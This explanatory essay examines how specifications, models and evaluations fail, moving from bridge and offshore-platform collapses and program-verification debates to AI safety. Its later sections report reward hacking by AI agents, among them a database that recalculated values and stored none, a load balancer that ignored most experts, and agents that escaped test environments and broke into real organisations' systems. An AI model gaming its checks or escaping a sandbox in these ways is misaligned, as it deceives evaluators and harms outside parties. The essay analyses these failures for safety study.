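Here too, there were earlier cases. The list that Belykh and colleagues compiled goes back to a German footbridge in 1972, and somebody filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. According to Ingenia, practising engineers did not know about the effect because such cases had received little publicity. Even an engineer who had read about them could not have designed against the effect by calculation, since nobody had measured the force. A long record of safe use did not rule out the problem either, because a bridge can carry crowds for fifty years without ever reaching the critical number of people.

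### Sleipner A, 1991

The platform Sleipner A was meant to produce gas in the North Sea. Its hollow concrete base, called a gravity base structure (GBS), was 110 metres high and made up of 24 large cells. On 23 August 1991, workers were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to test it before fitting the deck. At 05.49 they heard a loud bang, and water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* reports that the base sank about 18 minutes later, after all 22 people aboard had got off unhurt. The total loss was about $700 million.

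In *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000), Collins, Vecchio and colleagues traced the leak to a wall of one of the small triangular spaces between the cells. These spaces were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to resist high pressure. The wall failed in shear, meaning one part of it slid past the part next to it.

The designers' software had checked several thousand places in the structure under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Two errors kept the ends of the triangular walls off that list. The finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces between them, approximated the ends of the walls poorly and understated the shear stress there by 47%. The design method, taken from the Norwegian concrete code, overestimated how well a compressed wall resists shear.

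Collins and colleagues express the pressure on the wall as a depth of water:

| | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Pressure the wall had to resist safely | 70 m |
| The same, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Failure, as the code's method predicted it | 120 m |
| Failure, as a better analysis predicted it after the accident | 62 m |
| Actual failure | About 65 m |

According to the calculations, then, the wall was stronger than it needed to be. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also blames the arrangement of the steel reinforcement. The steel ties running through the wall stopped just below the place where it broke, because the calculations had shown no need for them higher up. Either continuing the ties upwards or making certain other bars half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water, according to Collins and colleagues. That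 would have taken the wall to about 85 metres, short of the required margin but enough to survive that morning.

The builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own investigation. It then confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections of the structure, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

Sea conditions were as expected. The finite-element error was an evaluation gap, since a more careful calculation from the same assumptions would have found the extra shear. The code's method misrepresented how concrete behaves, which is a model gap, and following it more carefully would have produced the same wrong answer. The American concrete code, which had influenced the Norwegian one, still contained the same provisions when Collins and colleagues wrote in 2000.

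Expensive and very formal quality assurance had missed both errors. The engineers did not have time to find every fault in the software before they needed a replacement, so they designed the new structure by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era. It was ready to go to sea in 1993.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways, 1981

The walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City belongs in a different category from these cases, though it is often listed with them. On 17 July 1981, two walkways, one above the other, fell into the crowded lobby and killed 114 people.

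In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one and carried the weight of both. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the ceiling to the upper walkway, and the other hung the lower walkway from the upper. The upper walkway's connections now carried both walkways, which doubled the load on them. Investigators from the US National Bureau of Standards found that the connections did not meet the city's building code, and that even the original arrangement would not have met it.

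An engineer could have prevented this without any new knowledge of steel or crowds, because the existing code and a sheet of paper were enough to show that the hotel's connections were too weak. The failure was a bug in the sense used in the front-door example, since the design didn't meet the code.

| Structure | What went wrong | What could have revealed it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary footbridge | Requirement gap | Asking what else people want from a bridge |
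| Tacoma Narrows | Model gap | Testing a model of the deck in a wind tunnel |
| Millennium Bridge | Model gap | Testing with a crowd above the critical number |
| Sleipner A | Evaluation gap and model gap | Calculating the shear by hand and testing a section of wall |
| Hyatt Regency | Violation of written rules | Checking the connections against the code |

### Where the comparison with bridges breaks down

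Famous collapses give a poor idea of why bridges usually fail. Fox estimated in the mid-1980s that perhaps 100 old, small bridges failed each year, mainly because of heavier traffic, fatigue and corrosion. Inspection and repair would prevent many of these. A participant in an online forum about AI safety made a similar point about shipping accidents that bring down bridges. Design errors seemed rare to him compared with managers cutting corners, builders making mistakes and operators ignoring manuals. Neither he nor Fox broke the failures down by cause, so it is unclear what share comes from a gap in the specification or the model.

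Bridges also have advantages that many other systems lack. Steel behaves the same way every year, and a slightly heavier crowd usually makes a bridge sag only slightly more. Fox said his firm's models came within 10 to 20% of the real structures, and a safety factor can absorb an error of that size. Code has no obvious equivalent of being "20% stronger than necessary", and a single unexpected character in the input can stop a program altogether.

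Long experience helps too. Fox praised the American standard for highway bridges, which had developed over fifty years, as a record of what engineers collectively understood about bridges. The computer scientists Spector and Gifford concluded that bridges resemble one another more than computer systems do, change more slowly, and seem to have far fewer ways to fail.

Fox may have trusted this experience too much. He said that it included practically every way a large bridge could fail, and that the danger lay in going beyond it. By then the Auckland bridge had swayed under the demonstrators, and fourteen years after he said this, the same effect surprised the engineers of the Millennium Bridge. Even if the physics stays the same, the conditions around a bridge change. Fox also warned that many older bridges had too little protection against ships, and in 2024 the container ship *Dali* brought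 down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore.

Most of these differences make bridges the easier case. If a gap in the model can go unnoticed in a field with stable materials, generous safety margins and centuries of practice, it can certainly go unnoticed in a field without them.

Bridge designers also want their bridges to stand, a difference that is harder to make up for with experience. In another discussion on the same forum, a participant argued that design rules work because the people who follow them are honestly trying to build a good bridge. He wrote that he could follow modern design principles and still make a bridge collapse by looking for places where the rules do not quite match reality. His opponent, who favoured mathematical proofs of safety, agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand a powerful adversary.

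He gave no example of such a design, and a modern code would be much harder to exploit than the rules of the 1930s. But Tacoma Narrows shows that it was possible then. A saboteur in 1938 who understood flutter could have submitted Moisseiff's design unchanged, and it would have met the accepted theory. The program that designed the town's footbridge was not meant to make people seasick, but nothing in it favors keeping steel that the two limits don't require.

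## Can proof or a more complete specification close the gap?

The town could hire a mathematician to prove that its program always returns the lightest bridge within the two limits. The proof would rule out bugs in the program, but the footbridge would shake as much as before. It would establish only the first of the four conditions for success, that the program satisfies S. A second proof could show that S and M together imply R. The other two conditions are that M is true of the world and that R captures what people want. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have argued about whether proofs can help with those two conditions and, if not, how much that matters.

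### One model behind both descriptions

*Program verification* is the practice of proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification. Smith argues that such a proof cannot show that the program will do what people intend. His argument runs as follows:

1. To build a computer system, people first form a model of the problem, which leaves out most of the world. A model for working out drug doses includes the patient's weight but ignores their taste in music.
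2. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree.
4. The proof can therefore succeed even if the model leaves out something important.
5. The computer acts on the world, not on the model. A real patient receives a real drug.

One of Smith's examples is a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road. Bicycles contain too little iron to set the detectors off. Suppose the specification is to turn the light green within a minute of a vehicle's arrival, where "arrival" means a signal from the detector. A programmer can prove that the program does this, but a cyclist will still be stuck at a red light. A simulation won't expose the problem either if its builders use the same model and include only cars. In 1960, a missile-warning system mistook the rising moon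 for an attack. Smith says a proof of correctness would not have given its designers any reason to think of the moon.

The second step is the easiest to challenge. If different people wrote the program and the specification, and only one of them remembered bicycles, the attempt to prove that the two agree would fail and expose the omission. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis say in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a proof has value only if the program and specification are independent. They add that this is rare in real projects, because people repeatedly revise each to fit the other. Independent authors can also overlook the same thing. In the 1930s, a second firm of bridge engineers would probably have checked the Tacoma Narrows design against the same static loads as the first.

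### A contract for a refrigerator

Perhaps the specification should have mentioned bicycles, and a careful enough one could mention everything. Smith tests this idea with the example of a company that orders refrigerators from an outside supplier and wants a contract so precise that it will be happy with anything that satisfies it. The first draft requires the refrigerator to keep its inside between 3 and 6°C, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make, and have a volume of half a cubic metre.

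This contract is too loose and also too strict.

| Nothing in the contract rules it out | A good refrigerator that breaks the contract |
|---|---|
| A cold plastic bag | One with a toaster running inside it |
| A refrigerator that weighs more than a ton | One that somebody has turned upside down |
| One that makes a loud noise | One spinning at 10,000 revolutions per minute |
| One that flings out projectiles when the door opens | One that somebody has unplugged |

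The company can add a clause for each item on the left once somebody has thought of it. The items on the right are harder because the fault lies in how people use the refrigerator, so the contract has to describe proper use. The toaster, for example, gives off about 800 watts of heat. If a refrigerator removes roughly two watts of heat for each watt of electricity, it can remove only about 400 watts without exceeding its power limit. No such refrigerator could meet both the temperature and power limits while the toaster was running. The company could ban toasters, but then it would need a rule about pans of hot soup, which people do put in refrigerators.

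Companies nevertheless buy refrigerators under short contracts, and suppliers don't send them plastic bags. According to Smith, this is because people read contracts with common sense, which covers countless assumptions that nobody could list. A proof checker lacks that common sense and would accept the bag. An incomplete specification is therefore most dangerous when nobody who knows what was wanted looks at the result.

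A longer specification also leaves more room for mistakes. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which required more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. They say that specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves. Checking that a specification of that size matches what people want can be as hard as checking the program directly.

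De Millo and colleagues also make a logical objection. What people want from a program starts out informal, while the program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no formal proof can cover that translation. An engineer could write a formal requirement above the specification, and a formal statement of purpose above that, but the top layer would still have come from somebody's informal idea. De Millo and colleagues thought this was self-evident and were distressed to learn that others found it controversial.

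### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

A specification might still turn out to be adequate, through care or luck. But Krentsel and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can establish that a specification is adequate for a system in an open, changing world.

To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept, in every situation that matters. One way would be to ask those people about every situation in advance. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why this fails:

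- People can often judge a result without being able to state the rule behind their judgment. The data store that passed its tests without storing the data is an example. Few people would think to write down that a store must store things, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they did not.
- People discover what they want as they use a system. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after a program has paid out its first refund of more than $1,000.
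- Nobody can list every situation that matters without a complete description of the world, which would mean closing the model gap first.

Another way would be to replace the people with a predictor of their judgments. But a predictor trained on past judgments could match all of them and still be wrong about a new case. A predictor written by hand would need to contain the unstated knowledge that was missing from R, and its predictions would have to change when people's judgments did.

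No proof can close the model gap, because a proof starts from M and so cannot establish that M has left nothing out. Engineers could skip M and test the system in the world, but some conditions, such as a large power cut, are too dangerous or expensive to create, and others do not exist yet. They could instead write a formal description of the world and prove that the system works in every situation the description allows, but that description is a larger M and could also leave something out. In the lift example, an engineer who has seen a worn brake might replace "the car coasts 8 inches" with "the car coasts between 8 and 12 inches". That is a better assumption, but the engineer still needs a reason to believe that no other fault will make the car coast 15 inches.

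The world can also change after the proof is finished, sometimes because of the system itself, as with the keypad lock and the spare room.

This argument is about what anyone can certify. It does not show that the gap in a particular system is large or that the system will fail, and most lifts do stop level with the floor. The same limit applies to every claim about the physical world, including the predictions engineers rely on when they build a lift. How worrying the limit is for a given system depends on how good its model is.

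### An exception: adding two numbers

Krentsel and colleagues allow that both gaps can be closed when people put explicit bounds on what they want and on what counts as the world. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255. Its output also has only eight bits, so it returns the remainder after dividing the sum by 256:

(x + y) mod 256

For example, an 8-bit adder that discards the final carry adds 200 and 100 to get 44. If the people responsible want only this, R can state their intent exactly. If the "world" consists only of the possible inputs and the mathematical rules for combining zeros and ones, M can describe it completely.

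An 8-bit adder has 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a tester could try them all. A proof becomes useful for larger circuits. A 64-bit adder has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, too many to test, but a mathematician can prove that the design adds every pair correctly.

The gaps are closed only for the arithmetic. A real chip might give the right answer too late, use too much power, or make mistakes when it is hot. To rule out any of these, an engineer would have to extend R and M, and each extension could have gaps of its own.

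Mathematics has a similar advantage, because the objects a theorem describes belong to the same formal system as the proof. But people still have to state the right theorem. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose somebody writes it as "For every number n, there are primes p and q, both greater than n, that differ by at most 2." A computer would accept an easy, sound proof of this statement, but the proof would establish nothing about twin primes, because p and q can be the same prime.

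### Dijkstra's firewall

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, one of the best-known advocates of proving programs correct, also thought a proof could not show whether a specification was the right one. But he treated this as a reason to divide the work. Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes a 1989 passage in which Dijkstra described a specification as a logical "firewall" between two problems. The *pleasantness problem* is whether a machine that meets the specification is the one people would like to have. The *correctness problem* is how to design a machine that meets it. Dijkstra recommended psychology and experiments for the first, and mathematics for the second.

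This matches the distinction between validation and verification. It is also practical, because a programmer with a precise specification for the keypad lock can work without interviewing the family.

Jackson replied that software and the world it deals with cannot be separated like this. Even a program that prints the first thousand prime numbers needs a programmer who knows what a prime is, and the specification takes that knowledge for granted. Separating them is even harder when software controls physical things, because parts of the software affect one another through the world. In a lift, one program might run the motor and another open the doors. They may share no data, but the motor program moves the car, and the door program responds to where the car is. How they behave together depends on the brake and the cable as well as the code. Jackson concluded that no intelligible formal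 specification could cleanly separate the behaviour of the software from that of its surroundings.

That goes further than the argument S, M ⊢ R needs. The argument depends on a boundary between the machine and the world, but not on anybody understanding one side without the other. In the lift example, the specification mentioned only motors and sensors, yet nobody could have chosen it without knowing how far the car coasts. Answering one of Dijkstra's two questions does not answer the other, but he was wrong to expect that different people, using different methods, could work on them separately. A programmer who knows nothing about lifts will not notice when the specification requires something dangerous.

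### An argument over what verification claims

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical attack in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that "program" can mean either an algorithm or a physical process running on a computer. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but people can learn about a physical process only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

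In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that program verification had never aimed to give an absolute guarantee of how a program would run on physical hardware, and that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed it did. They added that researchers in the field had carefully described the limits of their proofs.

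Fetzer answered that he had cited such claims, in publications by Dijkstra and by Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification. In 1969 Hoare had called programming an exact science because all the consequences of running a program could, in principle, be worked out from its text by deduction alone. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which reviewed the dispute for mathematicians. A reader pointed out that he had left out the words "in any given environment", which Hoare had used to describe where the program was executed. Barwise accepted the correction but said it did not settle the matter, because "environment" might mean the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer was right if Hoare meant the physical surroundings. If Hoare meant the description, the deduction is possible,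 but its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is.

Barwise thought both sides were prone to confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents. He saw verification as ordinary applied mathematics. Astronomers cannot prove where a satellite will be next year, but they can calculate it well enough to be useful. Verification does well by that standard, because engineers build computers to behave like their mathematical models and usually succeed. Some of Fetzer's other critics made the same point about logic gates, the tiny switches that make up a processor. They argued that a physical gate differs too little from the mathematical function it represents to justify Fetzer's pessimism.

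Despite their tone, the two sides agreed that a proof does not guarantee what a physical machine will do. Fetzer denied having said that verification was useless. He objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could give guarantees. De Millo and colleagues had already described how such a belief might do harm. They compared the design of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, to the *Titanic*. Euclid's designers had made no special provision for handling errors while a program was running, because verified programs should not have any.

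Fetzer was mostly concerned with the step from a program to the computer that runs it, and Smith with the step from the model to the world, which is usually much less certain. Barwise similarly distinguishes *program correctness*, which means that a program carries out the intended algorithm, from *computer system correctness*, which means that the whole system does its job in the world. The second also requires a model of the system's surroundings and users. According to Barwise, a computer or even the solar system is easy to model compared with a user's beliefs, wishes and physical abilities.

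### Two proofs that worked

Some of the early critics' predictions were wrong. De Millo and colleagues believed that nobody could ever verify a program large and flexible enough to do a real job. In 1985 Smith put the technique's limit at several hundred lines of code.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel (the innermost part of the system) with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The proof shows that the C code always behaves as its specification allows. This rules out whole classes of common faults, including kernel crashes and the memory errors that attackers often exploit. The original proof assumed that the assembly code, the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions) were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors, but assumptions about the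 hardware remain.

The specification of the seL4 kernel covers matters such as which programs may use which parts of memory. An autopilot running on seL4 could fly a drone into a hill while the kernel still fully met its specification.

CompCert is a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. Its proof shows that the compiled program behaves only in ways that the original program allows, provided that the original does nothing the C language leaves undefined. The original program therefore acts as the specification, which avoids the need to write a new one but preserves any mistake in the original. If somebody compiled Smith's factoring program with CompCert, the machine code would also factor 14 into 1 and 14.

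Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert against other compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs across them. After CompCert's developers had fixed some early errors in its unverified parts, Yang and colleagues found no case in which it silently produced wrong code in about six years of processor time.

But they did find a gap in CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for this number, which cannot go below −32,768. The model did not include that limit. No harm resulted, because the assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected the instruction.

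Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16, some of which could crash servers or produce wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the interface between verified and unverified code. The researchers found no errors in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although such errors are common in unverified systems.

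These results support both sides. Where a proof applied, the errors it was meant to exclude were absent or extremely hard to find. Years of ordinary testing had not achieved this for other compilers. The remaining errors were in the assumptions, where Smith would have expected them. But compilers and kernels are favourable cases, because processor manufacturers publish detailed manuals on how their chips behave, and the people who build a compiler largely agree on what it should do.

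### Could proofs make AI safe?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to apply proof far beyond these cases. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that people should build powerful AI so that it provably satisfies human requirements, and that AI will soon be able to do much of the work of producing the proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a more general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

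- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, or another checkable guarantee, that the system meets the safety specification if the world model is right.

In the terms used here, these are M, R and an evaluator.

This approach is attractive mainly because it protects against an adversary. A capable AI system might search for cases that a safety rule misses, like the imaginary saboteur at Tacoma. A sound proof rules out every violation as long as its assumptions hold, however clever the adversary is, so the adversary has to attack an assumption instead.

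The approach also addresses an objection from De Millo and colleagues, who thought verification would fail because nobody would read the long, boring proofs. A small program can check a long proof, so people don't have to read it or trust its author. AI systems can already write programs with machine-checkable proofs, although Krentsel and colleagues say that doing this for large, complex specifications is still an open research problem.

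In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, while most of the dangers people worry about are physical. To prove that an AI system never helps anyone make a dangerous virus, for example, researchers would need a world model that could predict, from a genetic sequence and a set of laboratory instructions, whether the result would make people ill. Nobody has a manual for the human body like the ones engineers have for processors.

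However, a world model can cover a range of possibilities, and Dalrymple and colleagues intend it to represent uncertainty. For example, an engineer could prove that an aircraft will stop on a runway for every friction value above some minimum and every tailwind up to 10 knots. Using ranges makes a false assumption less likely, but it does not help with a factor that nobody included. If the range is wide enough to be safe, the engineer may also find that no aircraft can meet the requirement.

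Engineers can also verify a larger system, which brings the specification closer to the outcome people care about. For the Airbus at Warsaw, a proof covering the software, the aircraft and the runway together could aim to show that the aircraft stops in time. As with any stronger requirement, the proof would need extra assumptions, in this case about speed, wind and water. Engineers can describe a computer's signals almost exactly, but not a wet runway. Enlarging the system therefore narrows the requirement gap but adds places where a model gap can occur. This can still be worthwhile, because engineers have to write down what the outcome depends on. It helps least when the outcome depends mainly on people or on biology.

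An incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows how even a simple assumption about an AI system's environment can fail. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on exercises that required breaking into computers, and the instructions stated that the models had no internet access. According to Krentsel and colleagues, a partner had set up the test environment wrongly, and in three of the 141,006 test runs later reviewed, models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. A proof that the models could do no harm inside an isolated network would still have been valid, but it would not have protected those organisations because the network was not isolated.

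Isolation is also much easier to check than the safety of a virus. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that engineers set a network to block all outgoing connections by default and confirm that it does so before a test begins. But someone has to inspect the network that the models will actually use.

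## Why does optimising against a specification make failure more likely?

Smith's first specification for factoring required only that A × B = C. Most programmers asked to meet it would write a real factoring routine, because they know what factoring is for, so the missing condition would do no harm. But if a computer tries thousands of programs and keeps the fastest one that meets the specification, it will keep the program that returns 1 and C, because that is faster than any genuine method of factoring.

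A designer who overlooks an omission in the specification may still produce a good design, but a search that rewards speed or low cost favours designs that exploit the omission, because skipping whatever the specification leaves out usually saves work. The town's bridge program removed all the steel that its two limits did not require. An engineer who had forgotten about vibration might have kept some of that steel out of habit, or because the steelworks sold beams only in certain sizes. The imaginary saboteur at Tacoma would have had to look for a weakness in the rules on purpose, whereas a search can find one just by trying to improve its score.

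*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that was asked to build a database within a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's first working version used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the test, because the agent had given the whole budget to an index and left no room for handling requests. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable design would leave that room. Once the specification explicitly asked for headroom, the same agent left about 15% of the memory free.

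Krentsel and colleagues use this difference to separate *reward hacking* from ordinary bugs. Suppose two parts of a program can change the same data at the same time and corrupt it. If a developer causes this by accident and the tests miss it, the program has a bug. If an agent removes the locks that prevent such clashes because the program runs faster without them, and the tests never create a clash, the agent has hacked its reward. The two programs could be identical, but the second was selected because its fault made it faster.

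Reward hacking doesn't require an intention to deceive. A cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects can tip the dust out and collect it again because this scores well. Krentsel and colleagues add that agents can make many more attempts than people can, and that they get more information about what the evaluator rewards from every error message and benchmark score.

### The best of a thousand

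Choosing the highest score can mislead people even when there is no loophole to find. Suppose an evaluator scores a number of candidate designs, and that for each one

score = true value + error

The error might come from a test that happened to suit that design. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody scores n candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

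The score is the sum of two such quantities, the true value and the error, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 1.54, or about 2.2. The true value and the error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's true value averages about 1.1.

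With 1,000 candidates, the largest draw averages 3.24. The winning score rises to about 4.6 and the true value to about 2.3.

The longer search has more than doubled the true value of the winning design, but the score now overstates it by 2.3 instead of 1.1. Someone who needs a design worth 4 and chooses this winner because it scores 4.6 will almost always get one worth less than 4. The winner is also further from the best design available. The best true value among 1,000 candidates averages 3.2, so choosing by score gives up almost a whole point, compared with less than half a point with ten candidates.

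However, as the number of candidates grows, the winner is less likely to be worse than an average candidate. The chance is 1 in n + 1 for n candidates, which is 1 in 11 for ten and 1 in 1,001 for a thousand. With errors like these, optimisation makes the score a worse guide to the winner's value, but it still improves the result.

Improving the evaluator can help more than extending the search. Halving the size of the errors would raise the winner's true value from 2.3 to about 2.9, while scoring ten times as many candidates would raise it only to 2.7.

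### Large errors and loopholes

If errors follow a normal distribution, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates. Large errors are much more common with a *heavy-tailed* distribution. With the Cauchy distribution, for example, an error above 5 occurs about once in 16 candidates.

If the errors follow the Cauchy distribution and the true values are still normal, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a true value of only about 0.06. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has a true value of about 0.006, so a long search does hardly better than picking a design at random. A score in the hundreds nearly always comes from one huge error, because no design is that good. If instead the true values have the heavy tail and the errors do not, an enormous score usually belongs to an exceptionally good design.

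An omission in the specification has a similar effect if a candidate can exploit it directly. Suppose the errors are normally distributed again, but one candidate in 1,000 uses a loophole. That candidate does nothing useful, so its true value is 0, but it scores 20, higher than any design that doesn't use the loophole.

| Candidates | Winning score, no loophole | True value, no loophole | True value with the loophole |
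|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A short search will probably miss the loophole. A search of 1,000 candidates finds it 63% of the time, and a search of 10,000 almost always does. People who lengthen the search see better results up to a point, then a collapse that they couldn't have predicted from shorter searches.

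Retesting the winner helps with chance errors. If the errors are normal and the second test has a fresh error of its own, the winner of 1,000 designs will score about 2.3 on average, which is its true value. But a design that uses the loophole will score 20 every time it takes the same test.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, summarise David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a useful measure can stop working. Besides favouring errors, a search may reach unusual designs for which the measure was never a good guide. Acting on the measure may change how it relates to the goal. Other people may also adapt to the measure, as a teacher does by drilling pupils on last year's exam questions.

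### Specification gaming

Researchers had been collecting examples of such loopholes for years before AI agents wrote whole programs. In *Specification gaming*, a blog post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term, also known as "reward hacking", as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had gathered about 60 examples, many from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

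In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

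In a boat-racing game, designers gave an agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, to help it learn the route. It went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another experiment, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. Replacing a written rule with human judgement did not remove the problem, because people could judge only what the camera showed.

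In most of these examples, the search exploits a requirement gap, but a search can also exploit a model gap. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a flaw in the simulator's physics made possible. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to a traffic-routing system whose designers never considered that the road network's software might have security holes.

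Krakovna and colleagues regard exploiting a flawed specification as a good sign when testing a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to meet its specification. The same ability produced move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo program and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and proved pivotal. But when a specification is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker algorithm would miss, and the weaker algorithm may end up closer to what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore expected correct specifications to matter more as algorithms improved.

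### A database that did not store the data

The same thing happened in ordinary software with the data store mentioned earlier, which passed its tests without storing anything. Liu and colleagues' system, Jitskit, uses several AI agents to write a complete key-value store for one particular job. A key-value store is a database that files each value under a label, called a key, and returns it on request. One agent plans a design, another writes the code, and a third interprets the test results. They repeat this for up to 50 rounds, trying to make the store handle as many operations per second as possible.

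The main correctness rule was that reading a key must return the last value written to it. After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported that one store had become about six times as fast. A human reviewer, surprised by the speedup, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads.

The benchmark calculated each value from the key and a short number called a seed, instead of using real data. The agent exploited this by making its store keep only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculate the value whenever the test read it. In the standard version of the benchmark, 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 GB, while 250 million seeds take up 4 GB. Keeping only the seeds let the store fit the whole job in memory and avoid the slower disk. Every answer was correct, so the store passed the correctness tests.

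Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include hidden randomness in the values so that a program cannot recalculate them, and that tests check whether the data survive a restart. They also ran Claude Code, a standard coding agent, with the same AI model and number of rounds but without Jitskit's planner, critic or auditor. The auditor is an agent that looks for reward hacking and writes new tests to block it. Claude Code hacked its reward on at least four of the 18 jobs. On one, a record of requests to a photo service, it too recalculated values instead of storing them. On another, it postponed part of its work until an untimed stage of the test.

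Optimisation also produced real improvements. On all 18 jobs, Jitskit's stores were faster than the best existing system that Liu and colleagues tested, by up to 4.6 times. But none of them reclaimed the space taken up by old data, which a store in normal use has to do. The speed test lasted only 30 seconds, so the stores never ran out of space.

### A load balancer that ignored most of the load

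*Mixture-of-experts* models, a common type of large language model, send each piece of text to only a few of their many smaller networks, called experts. Some experts receive much more text than others, so operators make extra copies of the busiest ones and spread all the copies across the machines to keep their processors equally busy.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, had AI models search for a better way to do this. A simulator gave each candidate program a score. Half of the score depended on how quickly the program rearranged the experts, and half on a balance factor:

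balance = average load per processor / load on the busiest processor

If four processors have loads of 10, 6, 4 and 4, the average is 6 and the balance is 0.6, where 1 is perfect. But a program can achieve perfect balance by dropping nearly all the work and leaving each processor with a load of 1.

One program the search produced achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then required every expert to have at least one copy. The best program they report after that change took 1.51 milliseconds to rearrange the experts, while an unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.5 milliseconds to achieve the same balance.

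Krentsel and colleagues regard this as a pure requirement gap, because the trick would work even in a realistic simulator. The key-value store trick also relied on a model gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable.

### When cheating changes the measurement

Reward hacking can also make it hard to measure how capable a system is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust. Adding more tasks would not be enough to solve the problem, because somebody would still have to decide what counts as completing a task.

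In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its own analysis, Hugging Face called this "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Krentsel and colleagues write that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring worked.

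### Does every mismatch matter?

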